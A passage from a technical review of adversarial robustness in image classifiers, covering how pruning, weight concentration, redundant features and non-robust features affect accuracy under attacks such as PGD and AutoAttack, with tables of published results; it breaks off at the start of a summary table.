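*Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) makes a similar claim and tests it with a stronger attack. Its method removes the weights that respond most to differences between kinds of image, such as photographs and sketches. On two image collections, the sparse networks were substantially more accurate under attack than the dense ones. The gap was widest under PGD at medium budgets, and at extreme budgets both kinds of network failed. The paper suggests that attackers may exploit the same weights, though it acknowledges that sensitivity to the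 kind of image and sensitivity to a perturbation are different quantities. PGD can also fail because of gradient masking, so this comparison would be more convincing with an attack that uses no gradients.

A network can become less sensitive to most pixels without losing any weights. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) compared ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different attack budgets. L∞ adversarial training pushed more gradient values close to zero and lowered the gradient's L1 norm. This happened even at small budgets that barely changed clean accuracy. Neither L2 adversarial training nor a penalty on large weights made the gradient sparser, which fits the dual-norm argument for linear classifiers.

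### Choosing the mask under attack

Adversarial pruning chooses the mask by its effect on attacked images instead of clean ones. It looks for the mask with at most K ones that minimises

Σ max L(θ ⊙ m, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) over all perturbations δᵢ within the budget.

The maximum over input perturbations is the same as in adversarial training. A weight that hardly affects the clean loss may matter a lot to this worst-case loss. For example, Mądry and colleagues' digit classifiers needed some of their filters only for adversarial training.

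*Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) surveys more than 50 papers and finds 26 adversarial pruning methods. Fifteen prune after training, six before and five during. Many give each weight an importance score, adjust the scores to reduce the loss under attack, and remove the weights with the lowest scores. One method instead removes the filters whose outputs contain the most fine detail, on the theory that adversarial perturbations consist mainly of high frequencies.

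The original tests varied too much to compare the methods. Piras and colleagues say that nine methods were originally tested with AutoAttack, although their table marks ten. Most of the others were tested mainly with PGD. Piras and colleagues therefore tested every method they could get to run on two datasets, two architectures and three levels of sparsity, for a total of 168 models. Fourteen models have no result, all on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers on which some networks failed to train.

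The table compares four methods that remove individual weights from a ResNet18 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, both in per cent.

| Method | Before pruning | 90% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 81.30 / 49.48 | 83.38 / 45.40 | 83.11 / 45.50 |
| HYDRA | 79.28 / 46.92 | 76.74 / 43.34 | 72.21 / 38.80 |
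| R-ADMM | 79.06 / 44.42 | 80.54 / 43.68 | 71.17 / 37.21 |
| PwoA | 81.30 / 49.48 | 83.29 / 45.35 | 76.33 / 28.95 |

HARP achieved impressive compression. It removed 99% of the network's weights while keeping 92% of its robust accuracy and raising clean accuracy by almost two percentage points. The removed weights were clearly surplus in some sense, yet the network was slightly easier to fool without them. If attackers exploited surplus weights, removing nearly all of them should have raised robust accuracy.

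Much of the difference between methods comes from how they spread the pruning over the layers. HYDRA removes the same share of weights from every layer, while HARP learns a separate share for each. Piras and colleagues tested a version of this idea that needs much less computation, removing the smallest weights and using a simple formula called LAMP to decide how many to take from each layer. With 99% of the weights removed, robust accuracy was 36.98% with LAMP, compared with 30.04% for an equal share per layer. The LAMP result is almost as good as that of R-ADMM, a far more elaborate method.

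### Preserving robustness and adding it

Adversarial pruning aims to preserve robustness that adversarial training has already produced. Testing whether pruning can also add robustness requires comparing each pruned network with its unpruned original. On CIFAR-10, the original is nearly always more robust. Among the methods for which Piras and colleagues give a score from before pruning, the only exception is HYDRA on the VGG16 architecture, where removing 90% of the weights raised robust accuracy from 42.78% to 43.81%.

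On SVHN the results were more mixed, and some pruned networks did better than the originals. The table follows HARP on ResNet18.

| Pruning | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.70 | 42.08 |
| 75% removed, whole filters | 92.07 | 46.80 |
| 95% removed, single weights | 92.75 | 45.95 |
| 99% removed, single weights | 93.38 | 34.42 |

A gain of almost five points is large, but pruning may not be the cause. After removing weights, HARP fine-tunes the network on adversarial examples, so the pruned network gets more adversarial training than the original. Separating the two effects would require fine-tuning the unpruned network for equally long. Pruning might also help by limiting overfitting, since adversarially trained networks can get worse late in training. The benchmark tests neither explanation.

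Earlier papers had often overstated how robust the pruned networks were. On CIFAR-10, the robust accuracies they reported under PGD were 1.7 to 6.4 percentage points higher than the AutoAttack results. For TwinRep, which prunes during training, robust accuracy at 90% sparsity was 49.30% under PGD but 42.93% under AutoAttack. Retraining the models or slightly different sparsity levels may explain some of these differences, but the reported accuracy was higher in every case.

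The ranking of methods also depends on the budget. Piras and colleagues ran an attack that finds the smallest successful perturbation for each image, so they could plot robust accuracy at every budget. HARP was the most robust at small budgets and HYDRA at large ones. FlyingBird, another method that prunes during training, typically led only in a narrow range around 8/255, the budget that most papers report.

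### Why easily pruned networks can be fragile

Engineers can make pruning less harmful by adding a penalty during training that concentrates a layer's weights in a few channels, so that the other channels matter little and can be removed. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* that this concentration makes a network easier to attack, whether or not it is later pruned.

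Their argument is easiest to follow for low-rank compression, which replaces a weight matrix W with one that acts along only a few directions. A matrix stretches its input by different amounts along perpendicular directions, and these amounts are its singular values. The largest is the spectral norm ‖W‖₂, which is the largest factor by which the layer can increase a perturbation's L2 length. The Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F measures the overall size of the matrix, and its square is the sum of the squared singular values.

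For a layer with h inputs and h outputs, Barsbey and colleagues prove that

‖W‖₂ ≤ [(1 − τ) / (1 − β)] · (√h / k) · ‖W‖_F.

The terms are:

- **k**, the number of singular values that count as dominant;
- **τ**, the share of the sum of all singular values that lies outside the top k;
- **β**, the spread within the top k, whose smallest member is (1 − β) times the largest.

The proof uses the fact that the singular values of W sum to at most √h · ‖W‖_F. The top k account for a fraction 1 − τ of this sum. Each of them is at least (1 − β)‖W‖₂, so their sum is at least k(1 − β)‖W‖₂, and rearranging gives the bound on ‖W‖₂. For a fixed ‖W‖_F, the bound rises when fewer directions dominate, when the other directions hold a smaller share of the sum, or when the dominant directions are more unequal.

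Two small matrices show the effect. Let A and B be diagonal matrices, with entries 5 and 5 in A and 7 and 1 in B. Both have a Frobenius norm of √50, or about 7.07, because 25 + 25 = 49 + 1. A lengthens every perturbation by a factor of five. B lengthens a perturbation along its first direction by a factor of seven and leaves one along its second direction unchanged. B is easier to compress because dropping its second direction loses little. The next table sets k to 1 and uses a lower bound from another result in the same paper, √((1 − hτ²)/k) · ‖W‖_F.

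| Matrix | τ | β | Lower bound | Spectral norm | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 0.125 | 0 | 6.96 | 7 | 8.75 |

The lower bound matters more for the argument because raising it forces a larger spectral norm, while raising the upper bound only allows one. The upper bound can also be very loose. For B with k = 2, β is 6/7 and the upper bound is 35, five times the true value.

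Deleting B's second direction leaves a matrix with 7 and 0 on its diagonal, so the spectral norm is still 7. In this example, concentrating the weights causes the harm, and pruning does not change it. That would explain how a compressed network can keep the vulnerability of the original network.

A large spectral norm doesn't always make a network vulnerable. If the classes differ mainly along B's first direction, B also stretches the gap between them by a factor of seven, and the attacker gains nothing. The attack also fails if the next layer ignores that direction. To allow for this, Barsbey and colleagues multiply the layers' bounds by alignment terms, which measure how much the strong directions of one layer feed into those of the next. The product is an upper limit on how much an attack can raise the loss. In small networks of varying rank, this limit was about ten times too high but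 correlated closely with the measured damage (0.947).

For L∞ attacks, the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of W replaces the spectral norm. Each row computes one unit's input, so concentrating weight in a few rows makes units easy to prune but raises this sum. Removing single weights within a row can lower it. A row with four weights of 1 and a row with one weight of 2 both contribute 4 to the squared Frobenius norm, but their absolute sums are 4 and 2. In the experiments, a penalty favouring sparsity in single weights could offset the harm from concentrated rows under L∞ attacks, but not the harm from low rank under L2 attacks. This may partly explain why Guo and colleagues found benefits from removing single weights.

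### Testing the effect of concentration

Barsbey and colleagues mostly compared unpruned networks trained with penalties of different strengths, which separates the effect of concentration from any effect of pruning. For networks without adversarial training, they normally used a quarter of the standard perturbation budgets, or 2/255 in L∞, because nearly all such networks fail at 8/255.

On CIFAR-10, ResNet18 networks became less robust as their channels or singular values became more concentrated, although a weak penalty on channels sometimes raised robustness slightly before a stronger one lowered it. A standard version of the penalty had a clearer initial benefit, which Barsbey and colleagues attribute to its shrinking all the weights at first. The overall pattern was the same under AutoAttack and under Square Attack alone. Since Square Attack uses no gradients, gradient masking is unlikely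 to explain the results.

They then fine-tuned two transformers that others had pretrained on large image collections: the vision transformer (ViT) on CIFAR-10, and the Swin Transformer, a related design, on SVHN. All accuracies are in per cent.

| Penalty strength | ViT, clean | ViT, attacked | Swin, clean | Swin, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0 | 38.3 | 88.9 | 38.4 |
| 0.01 | 89.3 | 21.9 | 88.0 | 32.6 |
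| 0.05 | 87.3 | 12.3 | 88.1 | 15.5 |
| 0.1 | 82.9 | 11.1 | 87.5 | 8.3 |

The Swin results are more striking because the strongest penalty lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points but accuracy under attack by 30 points. Someone who checked only clean accuracy would have seen almost no loss.

Fine-tuning CLIP on captioned photographs with the penalty also made it more vulnerable when it later classified ImageNet pictures, a task the fine-tuning had not covered. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions. The effect also carried over when a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100 had only its last layer retrained for CIFAR-10.

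Adversarial training made all the networks more robust, but those with more concentrated channels remained less robust than the others at the full budgets. When Barsbey and colleagues pruned an adversarially trained network that had the penalty, it never reached the clean or robust accuracy that the network without the penalty had before pruning. But at high pruning ratios, the network without the penalty collapsed and the one with it did considerably better. A designer who must remove most of the channels may therefore still want some concentration.

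If a few directions in a layer are strong for every input, a single perturbation that follows them, called a universal perturbation, should fool the network on many images. Barsbey and colleagues tested this by comparing two ways of making a network more sensitive. Enlarging all the weights made it more vulnerable only to ordinary attacks, while concentrating the weights made it more vulnerable to universal ones as well. Training against universal perturbations also made the dominant channels much more equal than training against ordinary ones did. These experiments are good evidence for the proposed mechanism, because a general loss of accuracy or capacity would not explain the difference between the two interventions.

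The bound also suggests two remedies, and each improved both the clean and robust accuracy of pruned networks:

- **Equal loss per layer:** instead of removing the same share of filters from every layer, remove as many from each layer as keeps the discarded share τ the same.
- **Smaller spread:** during training, penalise differences in size among the largest 5% of filters in each layer, which lowers β without making the network harder to prune.

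A third intervention, which penalises alignment between consecutive layers, also helped. Barsbey and colleagues doubt that such measures can remove the danger completely and suggest combining moderate pruning with other forms of compression.

They also examined HARP and a structured method called grouped kernel pruning. Both produced networks with smaller L∞ operator norms than simpler pruning did, although neither controls those norms directly. Adversarial training may explain HARP's result, because the network it was compared with had only ordinary training, but it cannot explain the result for grouped kernel pruning, which does not use adversarial training.

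### Are similar channels surplus?

In *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022) found that more robust networks had more channels that respond almost identically, which seem obvious candidates for removal. They compared networks trained with different attack budgets and treated a feature map, the output of one channel, as redundant if its cosine similarity to another active map was above 0.95. The pattern appeared in ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and was strongest in the larger networks.

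Carletti and colleagues looked for duplicates partly because error-correcting codes also use redundancy to withstand noise, but they interpret their result mainly as a loss of capacity. If only six of ten channels are distinct, the network can represent fewer patterns, which might explain part of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training. Duplicates would also be consistent with the lower last-layer entropy that *One Bit Matters* reported for more robust networks, because a copy adds no information.

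However, the measure may exaggerate the number of duplicates, because cosine similarity is high for any two maps that are positive almost everywhere. For example, the maps (5, 6, 5, 6) and (6, 5, 6, 5) have a similarity of 0.98, although one is high exactly where the other is low. Carletti and colleagues also found that robust networks have more maps that are active nearly everywhere, for every image. Some of the apparent duplication could come from this denser activity. Subtracting each map's average before comparing the maps would show how much.

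Guo and colleagues found that a penalty favouring inactive units could make a small MNIST network more robust. As the share of inactive units before the last layer rose from 45% to 76%, accuracy under a one-step attack rose from 28.6% to 39.9%, but it fell to 21.0% when the share reached 95%. Adversarial training gives much stronger protection, yet it reduces the share of inactive units.

Robust networks also contain features that their last layer hardly uses. Carletti and colleagues took a ResNet18 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 2 and retrained only its last layer on clean images. Clean accuracy rose from 64.43% to 72.23%, while accuracy under PGD fell from 33.38% to 20.36%. The features stayed the same, so these changes came entirely from how the last layer weighted them. Feature selection based on clean accuracy would probably keep the features responsible for the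 drop in PGD accuracy.

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, found that a layer can be redundant even when no two of its units are alike. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on a random 20% of the units in the penultimate layer of a ResNet50 pre-trained on ImageNet. Its accuracy was within 5% of that of a classifier trained on the whole layer, and different random choices worked about equally well. When k was large enough, k random units also did about as well as the layer's first k principal components, so each random set of that size seems to capture most of the variation that k numbers can.

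An adversarially trained ResNet50 had more of this redundancy. A random tenth of its units gave a representation more than 90% similar to the full layer's. But Nanda and colleagues measured similarity and accuracy on new tasks, not robust accuracy, so a random tenth might classify well and still be much easier to fool than the full layer. The amount of redundancy also depended on the task. On a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, an ordinary ResNet50 needed about 80% of its units to reach 90% of the full layer's accuracy, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10.

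If redundancy protects a network, a designer might try adding some. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Model Robustness against Adversarial Examples with Redundant Fully Connected Layer*, give a ten-class network twenty outputs, two for each class. The answer is right if either output for the true class has the highest score, and training encourages the two sets of outputs to differ. The idea is that an attacker who lowers one output for "cat" will leave the other in place. For a ResNet56 without adversarial training, they report the following accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

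| Attack | Ordinary last layer (%) | Redundant last layer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.27 | 94.23 |
| FGSM, one step | 31.10 | 80.41 |
| PGD, many steps | 0.00 | 83.57 |
| NATTACK, black-box | 0.00 | 20.09 |

These figures have two of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list. The one-step attack does more damage than PGD, and a black-box attack does far more damage than either. The true robust accuracy is at most 20.09% and probably much lower. None of the paper's twelve attacks was adapted to lower both outputs for the true class at once, the approach that defeated the dummy-class defence. Both sets of outputs also depend on the same features, so a perturbation that makes a cat's features look like a dog's can make both sets wrong. The second set adds only 650 weights to a network of more than 850,000, and it cannot restore information that the earlier layers have lost.

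Hardware faults can also show whether weights are surplus. On some chips, a defect can fix a weight permanently at zero, which has the same effect as pruning it, except that no one chooses the weight or retrains the network afterwards. Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, simulated such faults in a small convolutional network for MNIST. They trained it against PGD with a budget of 0.3, pruned up to 80% of its weights by size, retrained it and then set more weights to zero at random. The table gives averages over five runs, in per cent.

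| Weights pruned | Weights lost to faults | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 98.35 | 91.17 |
| 80% | None | 98.33 | 89.59 |
| None | 80% | 11.80 | 11.33 |

The networks in the last two rows have about the same number of working weights, but the pruned one is almost as accurate as the original, while the faulty one performs close to chance. Pruning could remove 80% of the weights with little loss of accuracy only because the designer chose the smallest ones and let the others adjust.

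Adversarially trained networks also lost clean accuracy at lower fault rates than ordinary ones, and the difference became noticeable above 20% faults. Dangarikar and Merkel suggest that the decision boundaries of adversarially trained networks are more easily disturbed. Pruning beforehand had no consistent effect on how well the networks tolerated faults, but the results varied too much to rule out an effect. With 40% faults and no pruning, clean accuracy averaged 70.41% with a standard deviation of 31 points, so the outcome depended heavily on which weights failed.

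## The cost in clean accuracy

Pruning removed 80% of the weights from a small digit classifier with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Removing the features that attackers use doesn't affect clean accuracy if those features are irrelevant to the label, but lowers it if they help predict the label and the remaining features don't carry the same information.

### One strong feature and a hundred weak ones

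*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) presents a simple model in which this loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

Suppose p is 0.95, d is 100 and η is 0.3. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 62% of the time. But the average of all 100 has mean 0.3y and standard deviation 0.1, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.6 can shift every weak feature by 0.6 against the label. The average then has mean −0.3y, and its sign matches the label only about 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.6 cannot reverse its sign, and a classifier that uses only that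 sign is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

The weak features are non-robust, and each one looks dispensable because dropping one of the 100 lowers the accuracy of the average by less than 0.01 percentage points. The next table shows the effect of removing more of them. Each row gives the best clean accuracy possible with the strong feature and the remaining weak ones, and the same classifier's accuracy under the attack.

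| Weak features kept | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.95 | 0.6 |
| 50 | 99.4 | 7.3 |
| 25 | 97.9 | 28.7 |
| 10 | 95.8 | 69.1 |
| 0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |

Removing half the weak features lowers clean accuracy by about half a percentage point, but the classifier still has almost no defence against adversarial examples. For JPEG, *One Bit Matters* recommends stopping when clean accuracy begins to fall. A designer who followed that rule here would gain very little robustness.

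The harm from weak features also depends on the attacker's budget, ε. If the attacker can shift each feature by only 0.1, the average of the weak features is still right 97.7% of the time, which beats the strong feature. For linear classifiers under L∞ attack, Tsipras and colleagues give a rough rule that a feature helps only if the average of y times the feature is at least ε. This follows from the dual norm, because each unit of weight on a feature adds that average to the margin and lets the attacker subtract ε.

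### A limit on every classifier

The trade-off in this model does not come from a poor choice of classifier. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if any classifier has clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ, then

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

against an attacker with an L∞ budget of at least 2η. With p at 0.95, the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

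To see why, suppose the label is +1 and the strong feature is right. After the attack, the strong feature is still +1, but the weak features look like those of a −1 input. Some clean inputs look the same, but their label is −1 and their strong feature is wrong. No classifier can tell the two cases apart, so an answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. Inputs whose strong and weak features disagree make up 5% of clean data but 95% of attacked data. Each point of clean accuracy gained on them therefore lowers robust accuracy by 19 points, and more training data would not change this.

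Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) object in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* that the attack in this model does not produce proper adversarial examples by their definition. With the numbers above, if the strong feature is +1 and the weak ones average −0.3, the label is over three million times as likely to be −1 as +1. Anyone who knew only the features would conclude that the attack had changed the true class. The bound is therefore relevant to images only if something other than these probabilities determines the label, such as a person who sees a cat and does not notice the weak features.

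Tsipras and colleagues also tested the idea on real data, with linear classifiers that separate handwritten 5s from 7s. On the training images, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 98.38% to 94.05% but raised accuracy at ε = 0.2 from 13.69% to 76.05%. (Their test figures for the robust classifier contain an error, since they show higher accuracy under attack than without one.)

They then used ordinary training but kept only the pixels most strongly correlated with the label. As they added pixels, clean accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell. With few pixels, the classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one. This is good evidence for feature removal, and gradient masking is not a concern with a linear classifier. However, the method suits centred digits, where a single pixel can strongly predict the label. In photographs, a cat may appear anywhere in the frame,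 so the useful features are patterns that a network has to learn.

### Separating robust from non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for such patterns in CIFAR-10. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, and robust if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst perturbation to each image that the budget allows.

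No one can list all the features in a deep network, so they used an adversarially trained network to select the robust ones:

1. Take a training image x with label y, and choose another training image at random as a starting point.
2. Adjust the starting image by gradient descent until it produces nearly the same features as x before the network's last layer.
3. Add the adjusted image to a new training set, with the label y.

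The features that the robust network ignores should change little from the starting image, which is unrelated to y. Ilyas and colleagues call the result a robust dataset. They made a non-robust dataset by the same steps with an ordinary network. The images in this second dataset still look like their starting images, so a picture of a ship may have the label "frog".

They then trained new networks on both datasets without adversarial training and tested them on the normal CIFAR-10 test images. All figures are percentages, and the perturbation budgets are measured in the L2 norm.

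| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust, ε = 0.25 | Robust, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary, on the non-robust dataset | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary, on the robust dataset | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Adversarial | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |

Removing features from the training data made the network more robust. Weak testing probably does not explain the gain, because accuracy at the smaller attack budget levelled off at about 48% as the number of PGD steps rose to 2,500. But the network lost ten percentage points of clean accuracy, and adversarial training gave better results on both clean accuracy and robustness. Part of the shortfall came from the difference between the training and test images. Under attack at ε = 0.25, a network trained on the robust dataset had an accuracy of 62.49% on new images made in the same way, compared with 48.27% on normal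 ones.

In a second experiment, they slightly altered each training image so that an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, then used that class as its label. For example, a picture of a dog that the network now classified as a cat was labelled "cat". A network trained on these images classified 63.3% of the normal test images correctly when they chose the new class at random, and 43.7% when they always moved each image to the next class on the list, compared with 10% for random guessing.

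The network had seen almost no correctly labelled objects, so it must have learned from the perturbations. Therefore, at least some of the patterns that attackers change help classify ordinary photographs, and removing those patterns may reduce accuracy.

But the loss in clean accuracy can be much smaller than these results suggest. The network trained on the non-robust dataset reached 87.68% accuracy, yet adversarial training, which discourages the use of non-robust features, lowered clean accuracy by only 4.4 points. A feature can predict the label well on its own and still add little to the others, and the robust features seem to carry much of the same information as the non-robust ones.

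### Objections and replies

The online journal *Distill* published several responses to the paper. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, summarise and answer them.

Gabriel Goh pointed out that a perturbation can also slightly strengthen a robust feature. When the new labels are random, robust features are otherwise unrelated to them, so the network could learn from even a faint trace. This might explain part of the 63.3% accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they designed the next-class version to prevent this. In that version, the robust features still indicate the original class, so a network that relied on them would label normal test images as the next class. The network did this for only 16.2% of those images and gave the true class for 43.7%.

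Goh also showed that a feature could count as non-robust under the paper's definition because it mixes a useful robust signal with a useless fragile one. A designer could discard the fragile part of such a feature without losing clean accuracy. In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues accept that their definition includes these features but argue that they cannot explain the results. They reason that an attack would change only the useless part, so a network trained on the next-class images would fail on normal ones.

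Eric Wallace suggested that the second network was simply copying the first, since networks can learn from many kinds of wrongly labelled data. The reply was that copying useful features is what the original paper claims happens. If the first network's perturbations had exploited only quirks that do not generalise, the copy would not have worked on new images.

Preetum Nakkiran made the broadest objection, that some adversarial examples are "just bugs". He constructed perturbations that fooled one network but not others trained in the same way, and a new network could not learn to classify normal images from them. Engstrom and colleagues agree that such examples exist, but say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that fixing the bugs would not be enough. If a large share of attacks are bugs of this kind, a defence might stop them without any loss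 of clean accuracy.

### How much is free to remove?

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to measure how often attackers exploit bugs. For each network they attacked, they trained four more from different random starting weights. If a perturbation also changed the average output of the other four, they took this as a sign that it had altered a real feature of the data. If that average hardly changed, they called the perturbation an adversarial bug.

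On CIFAR-10, 39.6% of successful attacks on an ordinary network scored low on this measure at an L∞ budget of 3/255, but only 0.2% did at 8/255. Bugs therefore seem to matter mostly for very small perturbations. But the measure may understate them, because networks with the same architecture could share a bug. In the experiments on superposition, attacks could also transfer because networks arranged their features in similar ways.

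Crawford and colleagues found that sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that keeps the loss low when the weights change slightly, reduced the number of bugs. An earlier study had found that the method gave some robustness without lowering clean accuracy. But the benefit was limited to small perturbations. In Crawford and colleagues' tests, robust accuracy rose from 3.7% to 7.5% at a perturbation size of 3/255 and stayed below 1% at 8/255.

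They also repeated the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues under L∞ attacks. A network trained on a robust dataset had 84.5% clean accuracy and 42.2% robust accuracy at 3/255, but only 2.0% at 8/255. An adversarially trained network had 87.8% clean accuracy, with robust accuracy of 83.2% at 3/255 and 61.6% at 8/255. The attack was targeted 100-step PGD, so AutoAttack would probably give lower robust accuracy.

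They expected bugs to explain the gap but found that most successful attacks at 8/255 had changed real features. When they used the network trained on the robust dataset to build another dataset, the new images resembled those made with an ordinary network. They attribute this to robust features being built partly from non-robust ones, which lets ordinary training pick out the fragile parts again. If so, cleaning the training data cannot fully control what a network learns from it.

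Medical images show more clearly how removing nonrobust features can reduce clean accuracy. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) trained networks on five collections of small scans and tissue images. They attacked the training images and gave them random new labels, as in the earlier experiment. Networks trained on these altered images scored well above chance on normal images, including 59.24% on a tissue collection where guessing would give 11%. The researchers used only random labels, so Goh's objection about traces of robust features applies here too.

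They then discouraged non-robust features with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images. The last two columns of the table give accuracy on test images that were not attacked but had noise, blur, changed contrast or other faults.

| Images | Clean, ordinary (%) | Clean, TRADES (%) | Faulty images, ordinary (%) | Faulty images, TRADES (%) |
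|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue (PathMNIST) | 88.55 | 76.08 | 24.89 | 45.78 |
| Retina (OctMNIST) | 82.90 | 72.60 | 27.72 | 60.90 |

TRADES lowered accuracy on clean images by 2 to 12 points across the five collections. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, networks trained with it were 57% to 74% accurate, while ordinary networks got almost nothing right. They were also more accurate than ordinary networks on faulty images in four of the five collections. A hospital whose scanners vary may therefore gain accuracy by giving up non-robust features, though Mouton and colleagues note that training on noisy and blurred images might reduce this advantage.

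An average can also hide the clean images on which robust training helps. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one adversarially trained at an L2 budget of 1, using 50,000 unmodified ImageNet photographs. Both networks were right on 66.14% of them, only the ordinary one on another 10.00%, and only the robust one on 4.28%, so the robust network's accuracy was 5.7 points lower overall. At a training budget of 3, the share that only the ordinary network got right grew to 16.93%, while the share that only the robust one got right shrank to 3.61%.

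Zhang and colleagues argue that fine detail had misled the ordinary network on the 4.28% of photographs. When they blurred these photographs by removing high frequencies, the network classified 31.8% of them correctly. However, it had got them all wrong before, so changing the images could only raise its accuracy on them. The same blurring made it misclassify 14.9% of the photographs that both networks had got right.

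They also found that cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the photographs from this group and added a similar number of others. This suggests that many were borderline cases, on which two ordinary networks might also disagree. The robust network's gains are real, but non-robust features may not explain all of them.

### The case against a necessary trade-off

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the trade-off comes from current training methods, not from the images. They measured the L∞ distance between each image and the nearest image of a different class.

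| Dataset | Smallest distance, test to training images | Smallest distance, training images | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

The figures for the last two datasets leave out a few duplicated or very noisy images. In every case, the smallest distance is at least three times the budget.

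Yang and colleagues then prove that separated classes allow perfect accuracy. If images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier can pick the class with the nearest possible image. A perturbation smaller than r leaves an image within r of its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier still labels it correctly. For CIFAR-10, a minimum distance of 0.212 would allow a perturbation budget of about 27/255, far above the usual 8/255. The bound of Tsipras and colleagues does not apply to such data because it depends on overlapping normal distributions.

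The theorem is correct, but it requires the distance to every image that could belong to a class, and the measurements cover only the images in the dataset. A sample from the model with 100 weak features would also look separated. By a rough calculation, the closest two inputs from opposite classes in a sample of 50,000 would be about 2 apart in L∞, more than three times the budget of 0.6, because with so many features two inputs almost always differ a lot in at least one. But that model provably has the trade-off, so the measured distances do not show that the trade-off is absent for photographs.

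The training results in the same paper are better evidence. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network had about 93% accuracy on attacked training images but only 43.51% on attacked test images. The network had enough capacity to be both accurate and robust on images it had seen, but this did not generalize well to new ones.

Yang and colleagues then added dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting. With TRADES on CIFAR-10, dropout raised clean accuracy from 84.46% to 84.69% and accuracy under ten-step PGD from 48.58% to 52.32%. With adversarial training on SVHN, it raised clean accuracy from 91.68% to 93.05% and PGD accuracy from 54.17% to 57.90%. With adversarial training on CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy but slightly lowered robust accuracy. Dropout improved both measures in the first two cases, so the networks trained without it had not reached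 a fundamental limit.

### More data and larger models

Additional training images have improved both clean and robust accuracy much more. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained vision transformers with TRADES on CIFAR-10 and 50 million images from a diffusion model. A medium-sized transformer trained on the original images alone had 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% accuracy under 40-step PGD. When nine tenths of its training images were generated, these figures rose to 94.40% and 73.77%.

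TRADES has a weight, β, that balances clean accuracy against robustness, with higher values putting more emphasis on robustness. With the generated images, however, raising β from 2 to 6 lowered both clean accuracy, from 95.21% to 93.07%, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack, from 71.22% to 70.69%.

A larger transformer with longer training reached 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% under AutoAttack at 8/255, both higher than the top RobustBench entry as of April 2026. Its clean accuracy is also a point higher than that of the leaderboard's ordinary network, which is a few years old.

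The comparison favours the robust model, which is larger and had far more training images. Fischer's bottleneck network, trained without adversarial examples, had 97.51% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and large transformers pretrained on other photographs exceed 99%. The robust model's clean accuracy is still about two to four points lower than theirs. The loss may be larger on harder tasks, since Wu and colleagues' best transformer had 82.45% clean accuracy and 44.07% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. More data has greatly reduced the loss, but no one has yet trained a network that approaches the perfect accuracy in Yang and colleagues' theorem.

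### The four approaches side by side

The table lists results for compression, masking, bottlenecks and pruning, with ordinary adversarial training in the last row for comparison. Each pair of figures gives accuracy in per cent, first without the change and then with it, and a dash marks a missing figure. Attack budgets are in L∞. The masking method with 50 features, MeanSparse and the pruned networks all started from adversarially trained networks.

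| Change | Data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack and budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
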